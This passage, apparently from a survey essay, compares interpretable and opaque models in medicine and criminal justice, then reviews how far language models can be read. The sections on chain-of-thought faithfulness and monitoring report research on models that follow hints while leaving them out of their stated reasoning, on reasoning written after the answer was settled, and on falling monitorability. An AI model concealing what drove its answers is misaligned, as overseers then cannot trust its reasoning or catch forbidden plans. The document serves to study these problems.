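Random forests and LogitBoost both combine many decision trees. The additive model with pairs came first on pneumonia and nearly tied for first on readmission. But the pneumonia differences are small. An estimated 470 of the test patients died, which gives each AUC a standard error of roughly 0.01, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because they use the same patients. The table also doesn't include a neural network. On this dataset the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

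The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time the pattern appeared on a labelled graph. Two other graphs showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, get care sooner and get more of it. In the abstract of a later AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana wrote that the old network had probably learned about chest pain too, without anyone knowing. Another graph exposed a flaw in the records. The risk was flat for heart rates between 40 and 120, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. Hospital staff had apparently treated all of those rates as normal, and they were recorded as zero in the data.

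An expert can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. For the invented patient, removing the −0.30 raises her predicted risk from 24% to 30%, and replacing it with +0.30 raises it to 37%. Retraining without the asthma column would be less reliable, because inputs correlated with asthma, such as chronic lung disease, could absorb part of the effect. The size of the new score is a matter of medical judgement, because the records contain too few asthmatics who went without intensive care to determine it.

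The repair would probably lower the model's measured accuracy. The test patients came from the same records, so the asthmatics among them also died less often, and a model that predicts this scores higher. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that learning any of these patterns improves accuracy on the test set. The more dangerous of two models can therefore get the better score on records like these. Caruana thinks the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, which needs to know what will happen under the usual care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

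The asthma case is limited evidence against opaque models, because nobody established what the networks had learned about asthma. A tester could have found out by switching the asthma input on and off for the same patients, but only after thinking to look, as with the word "portable" on the chest X-rays. The readable model also didn't need to be in use to reveal the problem, so a hospital could train one to look for faults in its data and then deploy a network. The network might still have learned further patterns that the readable model missed.

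The readmission model is also much harder to check. It has 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that added most to the risk for each of three patients. The model gave one patient a 93% probability of readmission, mainly because of 19 hospital stays in the previous 12 months. A doctor can use that explanation, but reading six terms per patient is not a dependable way to find another error like the asthma one among thousands of terms.

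### A secret score and three rules

COMPAS turns its long questionnaire into a risk score from 1 to 10. Experts designed it without machine learning, and its documentation describes a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and several subscales. Rudin concludes from this that COMPAS, which is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, would be interpretable if it were published.

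Secrecy also makes COMPAS's documentation hard to verify. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, plotted COMPAS scores against age for people in Broward County, Florida. If the documented formula were right, the lowest scores at each age should fall along a straight line, but they fell along a curve. They concluded that COMPAS probably doesn't treat age as its documentation describes, though only the company can confirm this.

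This secrecy affected Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State. According to *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), an opinion article by Rebecca Wexler in The New York Times, the parole board turned him down because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found an error in one of the inputs, but he didn't know how much that input counted and couldn't persuade anyone to correct it. The board later released him with the score unchanged. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) adds that a prison employee had ticked "yes" where he should have ticked "no". Rodríguez estimated the error's effect by finding another prisoner whose answers matched his except on question 19.

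Rudin goes further and says that the board denied him parole because of a miscalculated score. Wexler's articles support the claim that there was an error he couldn't properly contest, but they don't establish that a corrected score would have changed the board's decision.

Publishing a formula doesn't prevent such errors. The Public Safety Assessment, a score with only nine factors and a public formula, has also been wrong in serious criminal cases. Rudin and colleagues mention one in which a miscalculation led to the release of a man who then committed murder while on bail. They argue that errors are much easier to find in a simple model, though someone still has to check for them.

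*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a short public rule list could predict reoffending as well as COMPAS. Its algorithm, CORELS, applies Rudin's search formula to rule lists, with the penalty set so that each rule must cut the error rate by at least half a percentage point. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the best result each partial list could achieve once completed. If that result is worse than the best complete list so far, the algorithm discards the partial list and all its extensions. Once no candidates remain, the best list is provably optimal for that training data, penalty and menu of conditions.

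The records covered 6,907 people in Broward County, and 46% of them faced a new charge within two years. The researchers divided the records into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. In seven of the ten rounds, CORELS produced this list or one very like it:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new offence.
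2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three previous offences, predict a new offence.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict a new offence.
4. Otherwise, predict no new offence.

The lists were right for 66.5% of people on average. COMPAS was right for 66.0%, if scores of 5 or more count as predictions of a new offence. Predicting "no new offence" for everyone would have been right for 54% of people.

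With a list this short, a small change in a person's details can reverse the prediction. A man of 22 with two previous offences gets a "yes", which changes to a "no" when he turns 23. In the other three rounds, CORELS added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three previous offences, so he would still get a "yes" at 23. His prediction can therefore depend on which tenth of the records the researchers held back. This is how a large Rashomon set can affect an individual. He can at least see which rule applied to him and dispute it.

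The rules also help clarify the argument over race. CORELS and COMPAS both wrongly predicted new offences more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, and the two systems made this error at similar rates. The CORELS rules use only age, sex and previous offences, so race can't affect their predictions directly. Angelino and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because Black defendants in the records were, on average, younger and had more previous crimes (4.4 against 2.6). This explanation doesn't show that the gap is fair, and they don't claim that CORELS is fair. But people can at least argue about whether a court should count age and previous offences in this way.

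Some features of the comparison favour CORELS. It was trained on Broward County's own records, while experts had designed COMPAS beforehand, and converting COMPAS's ten-point score into a yes or no discards information. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that the records also include too many people who reoffended, because ProPublica did not apply the two-year cut-off to them. Both models were tested on this flawed data, but CORELS was also trained on it.

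Neither model predicts reoffending well. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), a model based on raw COMPAS scores and race had an AUC of 0.68 in Broward County, in line with results elsewhere. At most, the comparison shows that COMPAS, with more than 130 questions and a secret formula, did not predict visibly better than a model with three rules.

### The FICO credit challenge

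Lenders' data is similar in form, with a few dozen named facts about each applicant and a yes-or-no outcome. In 2018 FICO released anonymised records of about 10,000 people who had applied for home-equity credit (borrowing secured on a house). It invited teams to build an opaque model that predicted who would fall seriously behind on payments, and then to explain it. A Duke University team that included Rudin instead submitted a readable model, which grouped related facts into subscores, including one for past delinquency, and combined the subscores into an overall risk. The team reported that this model was about as accurate as the opaque models they had tried.

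This fits the pneumonia and COMPAS results, but the researchers behind it favoured readable models and chose which opaque models to compare them with. Credit records also have a gap similar to the one behind the asthma rule, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. A model that is accurate on past borrowers may therefore be wrong about the people the lender used to refuse.

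### When a small gap in AUC matters

A more recent comparison found a modest advantage for opaque models. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) trained four types of opaque model and an additive model without pair terms on public datasets. On the yes-or-no tasks, the average AUC was 0.917 for the opaque models, 0.900 for the additive model, and 0.883 for a linear model. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap between the opaque and additive models to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another.

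These figures are averages over eight tasks, including spam filtering and wine quality as well as diabetes and heart disease, so the gap could be large on one task and absent on another. The 0.917 figure also averages four types of opaque model, and the best of them may have scored higher. Pair terms could recover some of the loss. In the pneumonia data, ten pairs raised the additive model's AUC by 0.003.

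A gap of 0.017 means that, out of 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case, the opaque models rank about 17 more correctly than the transparent ones. Hospitals use the scores differently, acting on every patient above a threshold. Suppose that sick and healthy patients' scores follow two bell curves of equal width, and that a hospital accepts false alarms for 10% of healthy patients. A model with an AUC of 0.917 would then detect about 75% of the sick patients, and one with an AUC of 0.900 about 70%. If 50 in every 1,000 patients are sick, the opaque model would find two or three more of them with the same number of false alarms.

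Whether that matters depends on what happens to the patients the model misses. If the alarm is for sepsis, where each hour of delay can be fatal, two or three missed patients per 1,000 are a strong reason to use the opaque model or to improve the readable one. If the model decides who gets a reminder call after leaving hospital, being able to check it may matter more. The hospital also has to ask where the opaque model's advantage comes from, because the gain of 0.017 could come from patterns like the one about asthma.

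AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are the right size. Halving every patient's predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged, but it would mislead a doctor who read "10%" for a patient whose risk was 20%.

### Testing whether a replacement is no worse

Finding no significant difference between two models doesn't show that they are equally good, since a small test may miss a real difference. A non-inferiority test is stricter. Before seeing any results, a hospital decides how much worse the readable model may be, for example two percentage points of accuracy. The readable model passes only if the data rule out a larger drop in accuracy.

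Both models classify the same patients. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect the difference in accuracy. If the two models are in truth equally accurate, the number of patients needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2 \, \psi}{\delta^2}$$

where $\psi$ is the proportion of patients the models classify differently and $\delta$ is the margin. The constant $z_{\alpha}$ is 1.96 for a 2.5% chance of passing a model that is worse by the full margin. The constant $z_{\beta}$ is 1.28 for a 90% chance of passing one that is just as good. With 10% disagreement and a two-point margin,

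$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2 \times 0.10}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}630$$

The models would disagree about roughly 263 of these patients. If each model were correct for half of them, the estimated difference would be zero, give or take 1.2 points, and the readable model would pass. It would still pass if it were correct for about 20 fewer patients than the opaque model. The test would need four times as many patients for a one-point margin, or twice as many if the models disagreed about 20% of patients.

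Overall accuracy is often the wrong thing to test. If 5% of patients have a condition, a model that never detects it is still 95% accurate. A hospital would rather know the model's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, which can be measured only on sick patients. With the same margin and the same rate of disagreement among sick patients, the test needs 2,630 of them, or about 52,500 patients in all.

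This standard can be applied to the published comparisons. Across the ten rounds, CORELS was half a percentage point more accurate than COMPAS on 6,907 people. Angelino and colleagues don't report how often the two disagreed, but with those accuracies it was at most about 67% of the time. Even at that rate, the interval for the difference in accuracy would run from about 1.4 points worse to 2.4 points better for CORELS, so it would pass with a two-point margin. This check is weaker than a planned test because it treats the ten test sets as one sample and sets the margin after the fact. The flaws in the data also affect the result.

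The pneumonia comparison includes too few deaths for a sensitivity test of this kind. If the additive model and LogitBoost disagreed on 10% of the roughly 470 deaths, the uncertainty in the difference between their sensitivities would be nearly three percentage points either way. Even if both predicted the same share of deaths in this sample, the additive model's true sensitivity could still be two points lower.

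### What these comparisons leave out

None of these comparisons included an LLM, so they can't show whether an additive model would match one at estimating risk from a table of measurements. To find out, a hospital would have to run both on the same patients and hide the outcomes from both. It would also have to decide whether the LLM may read the doctors' notes. If it does, a better result might come from the extra information rather than the type of model.

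The models in these studies also started from facts that people had already extracted and named. The 46 pneumonia inputs include "altered mental status", which someone had to examine the patient to record, and "lung infiltrate", which required someone to interpret an X-ray. If an LLM extracts these facts instead, its mistakes will look like ordinary entries in the readable model's input table.

Each model also returned a single number or a yes-or-no answer, which anyone could later check against a recorded outcome. A discharge letter can omit an allergy, state a made-up dose or give the right advice in words the patient misunderstands, and AUC doesn't measure any of those errors.

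## How far ordinary language models can be read today

A readable replacement for an LLM has to be easier to understand than the LLM already is. People can read the text an LLM writes before it answers. Researchers who have the weights can examine the model's activations, and anyone with access can test it on thousands of invented cases to see what changes its output.

### What a chain of thought adds

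Many LLMs now write a chain of thought, intermediate text before the answer. If a doctor asks for a drug dose, the model might write that the patient's kidneys are weak and that the kidneys clear this drug, so half the usual dose is safer. Point scores and additive models don't produce this kind of text. The pneumonia model adds 1.00 for very low blood pressure, but the doctor has to know why that is dangerous. A chain of thought also works for tasks with no fixed list of inputs, such as drafting a discharge letter, and readers can follow it without knowing statistics.

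The text can also be part of the computation, because the model takes each token it has written as input for the next. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before producing a token. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a model can extend a calculation beyond that limit only by writing intermediate results into the text and reading them back. A long enough calculation must therefore leave something in the text. Shorter calculations can take place entirely inside the layers, and the text may not mention everything that affected the answer.

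### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers test whether a model's chain of thought leaves out something that influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

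Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The answer switched to the hinted option in 10,276 runs, and by his main measure the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another, with little relation to size. It also depended on the type of hint and on who did the scoring:

| Hint in favour of the wrong answer | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search, then three LLM judges |
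|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found it by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counts any mention of the hint, and it found the professor mentioned in nearly every case. Claude, which had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, found that it did in barely more than half. A reader would often see that the professor's opinion had come up without learning that it had changed the answer.

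DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on Young's main measure, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader criterion, and the model may have changed. The percentages therefore depend on the test as well as the model.

Even an incomplete chain of thought gives a reader some reassurance. Suppose an improper influence changes 20% of a model's answers, and the reasoning reveals it 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the reasoning for one answer mentions no such influence, the probability that there was one falls from 20% to about 7%. At the lowest disclosure rate in Young's study it falls only to 13%, and at the highest to about 2%. Such estimates could help a hospital decide which answers to check first, but they wouldn't let a parole board assure a prisoner that a particular fact had not counted against him.

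People who see only the final answer learn much less. A rougher keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, doctors can benefit from the reasoning only if their hospital shows it to them.

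### Reasoning that follows the decision

A model may also settle on an answer before it writes its reasons. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. The first used a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations. The second cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. The third had a separate LLM read the text so far and judge whether it had reached an answer.

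On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, well before the reader LLM could find an answer in the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. This difference between the two kinds of question was larger in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS-120B. Boppana and colleagues also stopped the models early once the probe was confident, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. Much of the text on the easier questions therefore did little to determine the answer.

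A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, a well-known weakness that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work for Guide Labs, which is developing a rival design, but the objection is sound. The forced answers partly address it, because in those cases the model itself produced the answer early.

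Intervening on a model's activations gives stronger evidence. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), a probe predicted with high confidence whether a model would decide to call an outside tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new decision.

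Decisions don't always form this early. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines a model that chooses actions. For the first three-quarters of the model's reasoning, a probe had an AUC between 0.64 and 0.68, little better than a prediction from the text alone. The probe's AUC reached 0.976 only at the end, when the activations may simply have held a copy of what the model had just written.

A model's stated reasons can be true even if it settled on an answer before writing them, just as a doctor can recognise measles at a glance and then correctly list the signs. But the text is a poor record of how the model reached its answer when a question depends mainly on recall. Many clinical questions are of this type, such as the maximum daily dose of a common drug.

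### Whether the text stays useful for monitoring

Some uses of a chain of thought don't require a full account of the computation. For example, a company may only want to detect when a model is planning something forbidden. Monitorability is the degree to which a reader can detect such behaviour from the text. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that an unfaithful chain of thought can still be highly informative for this purpose.

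Monitorability can fall as developers release new models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping lets a model do more steps without writing anything down, so there is less reason to expect long calculations to appear in the text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

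### Splitting activations into features

Researchers who want to look behind the text need units they can interpret, and single neurons respond to too many unrelated things. One hypothesis is that a network represents each feature, such as "French city", as a direction in the space of its activations. It could then store more features than it has neurons, provided that only a few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a short sum of such directions:

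$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $x$ is an activation, the list of numbers at one position in one layer, $b$ is a constant, each $d_j$ is a learned direction, and $z_j$ is how strongly that direction is active. Training minimises the error in reconstructing $x$ while keeping almost all the $z_j$ at zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each activation had 2,304 numbers. Each autoencoder had 73,728 directions, of which about 160 were active at a time in a typical setting.

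The directions have no labels at first. To label one, software collects up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly, and an LLM describes what they have in common. A second LLM then uses this description to predict which of 100 other passages activate the direction. If it predicts well, the description is at least a good summary of when the direction is active.

Editing can show whether the directions affect the model's output. For example, in the sentence "Paris is in France", the autoencoder converts the activation at "Paris" into a list of strengths. The software learns from examples which strengths to replace, and swaps in the corresponding ones for "Tokyo". It then turns the edited list back into an activation and lets the model continue. If the edit succeeds, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

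### Near-random features that score almost as well

Good scores on these tests don't prove that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

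The researchers then restricted what autoencoders could learn from real activations. One version fixed the directions at random values. In another, the directions could change during training but had to stay near their random starting points. The best restricted versions did nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders on labelling (0.87 against 0.90) and on picking out concepts such as sentiment (0.69 against 0.72), and about as well on edits like the Paris one (0.73 against 0.72).

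This result is less damaging to autoencoders than it may sound, because the near-random version could still learn a lot. "Near" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the random starting direction, where 1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles, so a direction can satisfy the limit and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction that it started out unrelated to. When the directions were completely fixed, the score for edits fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, although the score for picking out concepts still matched that of an ordinary autoencoder in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. In high-stakes use, a convincing label on a feature is therefore weak evidence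 until someone has compared it with a random baseline.

### Tracing a circuit from question to answer

An autoencoder lists the features in one layer but doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Circuit tracing tries to recover those connections for a single prompt. A well-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, published in 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might look up Texas as an intermediate step, or it might only have memorised that Dallas and Austin go together.

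The researchers first trained transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and use a small number of active features to imitate an MLP's output. They substituted these for the model's MLPs and ran the prompt. They held the attention patterns fixed so that they could calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. After they removed the weak connections and grouped similar features, the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, alongside a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, they replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento".

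Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. The researchers chose the prompts themselves, so this figure does not estimate the success rate for medical or legal questions. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, so their random baselines might not do equally well here. Ordinary LLMs are hard to read partly because they have so many connections, so some developers train models with very few.

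### Reading the words a model is ready to produce

Gurnee and colleagues developed a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens, which needs no autoencoder. It measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ would change the final layer's activation at that position and every later one, $t'$. They then averaged the result over positions and 1,000 texts:

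$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of tokens. Averaging $J_\ell$ over many texts removes effects specific to one text and leaves what the activation generally makes the model likely to output.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and then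 the answer 49 reached the top of the list in successively later layers.

These swaps answer the objection that a readable concept may play no part in the computation. Gurnee and colleagues also built a representation of the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part held about 10–15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the readable part.

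But much of what a model does bypasses this readable part. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the readable part. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens may therefore show no useful trace of a habitual response. For example, if a model routinely links a symptom to a drug, that association might shape its recommendation without appearing in the lens.

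The lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the researchers could not interpret some lists in later layers. They don't claim that monitoring with the lens would catch every harmful plan. The success rates come from Anthropic's work on its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model.

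### Fitting a formula to an LLM's medical predictions

People without access to a model's weights can still study it through its answers. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) invented 20,000 patients, asked three LLMs to estimate how well each patient's kidneys filtered blood, and fitted a formula to the answers. Doctors estimate this filtering rate from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A 2009 equation also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, but the medical consensus is now against this adjustment.

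The fitted formulas multiplied the estimated kidney filtration rate for Black patients by 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With Claude's multiplier, an estimate of 52 for a white patient becomes about 64 for a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine. Doctors commonly treat a persistent rate below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease, so the Black patient's disease could go unnoticed.

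This is a post hoc explanation by a second model, the kind Rudin distrusts. But it avoids the weakness she found in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, where race might have stood in for age and criminal history. Han and colleagues drew each input independently, so race is not a proxy for anything else in their data. The multiplier therefore measures how the LLM's answers change with race, but not how the network produces that change.

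In another experiment, the researchers asked the models to estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke from 20 risk factors, collecting ten answers per patient. The effects of some factors differed between models. For example, higher uric acid raised the estimated risk with GPT-4 and Claude but lowered it with Gemini, contrary to medical evidence. The researchers then applied the fitted formulas to 357,113 real people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. GPT-4's formula ranked people by risk slightly better than a standard risk equation did (0.736 against 0.726 on a measure similar to AUC). But it predicted an average risk of 13.7%, when only 6.4% of the people had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. A hospital that needed only the ranking could use the readable formula without the LLM.

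A formula of this type can agree with an LLM on average but differ for a particular patient. Here, the LLMs' kidney estimates clustered around certain values, while the formula's varied smoothly. The formula also covers only the inputs the researchers chose. These three LLMs are now old, and a hospital would have to repeat the work for each new version.

### One answer, one type of behaviour, a whole model

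Suppose a hospital uses an LLM to estimate kidney function. A doctor can read the model's reasoning for an estimate, then change the patient's race and run the case again. A researcher with access to the weights can also check whether a suspected concept was active and whether swapping it for another changes the estimate, but a hospital that pays to use a company's model usually doesn't have that access. Rerunning the case and swapping the concept both test a reason that somebody already suspects, and neither can show that nothing else affected the answer.

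Thousands of test cases can give a precise figure for one type of behaviour, such as the effect of race on a model's kidney estimates. The figure applies only to that version of the model and to cases written in the same way, but within those limits it is stronger evidence than any single explanation. Someone still has to think of testing for race. It is harder for inspectors to find a fault that nobody has pointed out to them. Researchers study this problem with blind tests such as Pando, in which they plant faults for inspectors to find.

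Nobody can give a complete account of a whole LLM. Circuit tracing covers one prompt at a time and often fails, and the Jacobian lens can read at most a tenth of the variation in an activation. The additive model for pneumonia, by contrast, has 46 curves and ten pair terms, and a doctor can go through all 56 and confirm that no other input affects the score. An alternative to an LLM would be meaningfully more interpretable if it allowed the same check on tasks that now require an LLM.

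## Language models trained with very few connections

One way to make a language model easier to check in full, as a doctor can check the additive pneumonia model, is to train it with very few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe small models from OpenAI in which as few as 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. (Leo Gao, who led this work, is not the Gao whose survey sorts readable language models by design.)

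### Why ordinary networks are tangled

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that in an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly all the weights are nonzero and each neuron connects to thousands of others. Sparse autoencoders are based on the hypothesis that such a network stores more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. If so, the features' patterns of activity must overlap, and a single neuron takes part in several of them.

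Two neurons can represent three features. Suppose the network represents feature A as the activations (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). To test for a feature, a later part of the network multiplies the current activations by that feature's pair of numbers and adds the results. When only A is present, the test gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so ignoring negative results gives the right answer. When A and B occur together, each scores only 0.5, so the arrangement works best when features rarely coincide. But the first neuron responds to all three features, and a person who inspects a weight attached to it can't tell which feature the weight is for.

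In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured this mixing in a small language model. They first trained a model with 8,192 neurons in each MLP and allowed only eight to be active at a time, which made most neurons specialise. They then trained a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one. Each neuron in the dense copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

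Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Python code. After each training update, their software keeps the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero:

$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{Top}_k(W + \Delta W)$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of weights, $\Delta W$ is the change the training algorithm computes, and $\mathrm{Top}_k$ keeps the $k$ entries furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. If an update produces the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05, and $k$ is 2, the matrix keeps 0.9 and −0.4. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update moves it further from zero than one of the kept weights. The network starts dense, and $k$ usually falls steadily over the first half of training.

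This limit discourages superposition. If the model spreads a concept over ten channels of its running total, each neuron that uses the full pattern needs ten weights to read it. A model with few weights does better to give the concept its own channel. Because the limit applies only to nonzero weights, the researchers can also widen the network to make room for more concepts without adding nonzero weights.

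The model has one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. The table is large but easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store common token pairs.

### Finding the part that does a task

A model with few connections may still be hard to understand, so the team measured how small a part of the model could do a given task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing some code. In one task, it must follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable is a set and with `+=` if it is a string.

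They treated the model as a collection of nodes joined by edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one channel of the running total. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, pruning software learns which nodes to keep by minimising

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes kept}$$

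where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each extra node. The aim is the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The software mean-ablates all the other nodes, which means that it fixes each one at its average activation over the training data. A node fixed in this way still contributes a constant, but it carries no information about the code in question.

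The researchers counted the edges in each circuit and averaged the counts over the tasks. Circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The sparse circuits were sufficient, since they could do the tasks with everything else ablated. They were also necessary, because ablating only the circuit severely damaged the full model's performance. Setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but worsened the model's code prediction. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and predicted code better.

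### A circuit that closes a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for matching the marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The string opens with the token `("` or `('`. One neuron in the first MLP produces a signal that is positive for both tokens, so it detects an opening quotation mark. Another produces a signal that is positive for the double mark and negative for the single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second. If $k_t$ is the detector's signal at position $t$, $v_t$ is the signal for the type of mark, and $q$ is a positive constant, the head's output at the end of the string is essentially

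$$o = \sum_t a_t v_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q k_t}}{\sum_s e^{q k_s}}$$

Suppose $q k_t$ is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at 50 other positions. The opening mark then receives about 98% of the attention, so $o$ has the same sign as the signal there. A positive output makes the model close the string with `")`, and a negative one with `')`.

A person could work through this calculation on paper, so the circuit meets Lipton's standard of simulatability for this one task. Interpreting it took a researcher about a day, and the team picked it and two others because they looked simple. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine of them. The other edges may matter on other kinds of code. The researchers found that only some of the nodes keep exactly the same meaning across all the training data.

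### A fault that the circuit revealed

Another circuit predicts whether a list closes with `]` or, when one list is inside another, with `]]`. The choice depends on how many brackets are open. One attention head attends equally to all the preceding tokens, so it computes the average of a signal that marks open brackets. A second head uses a high average to identify a nested list.

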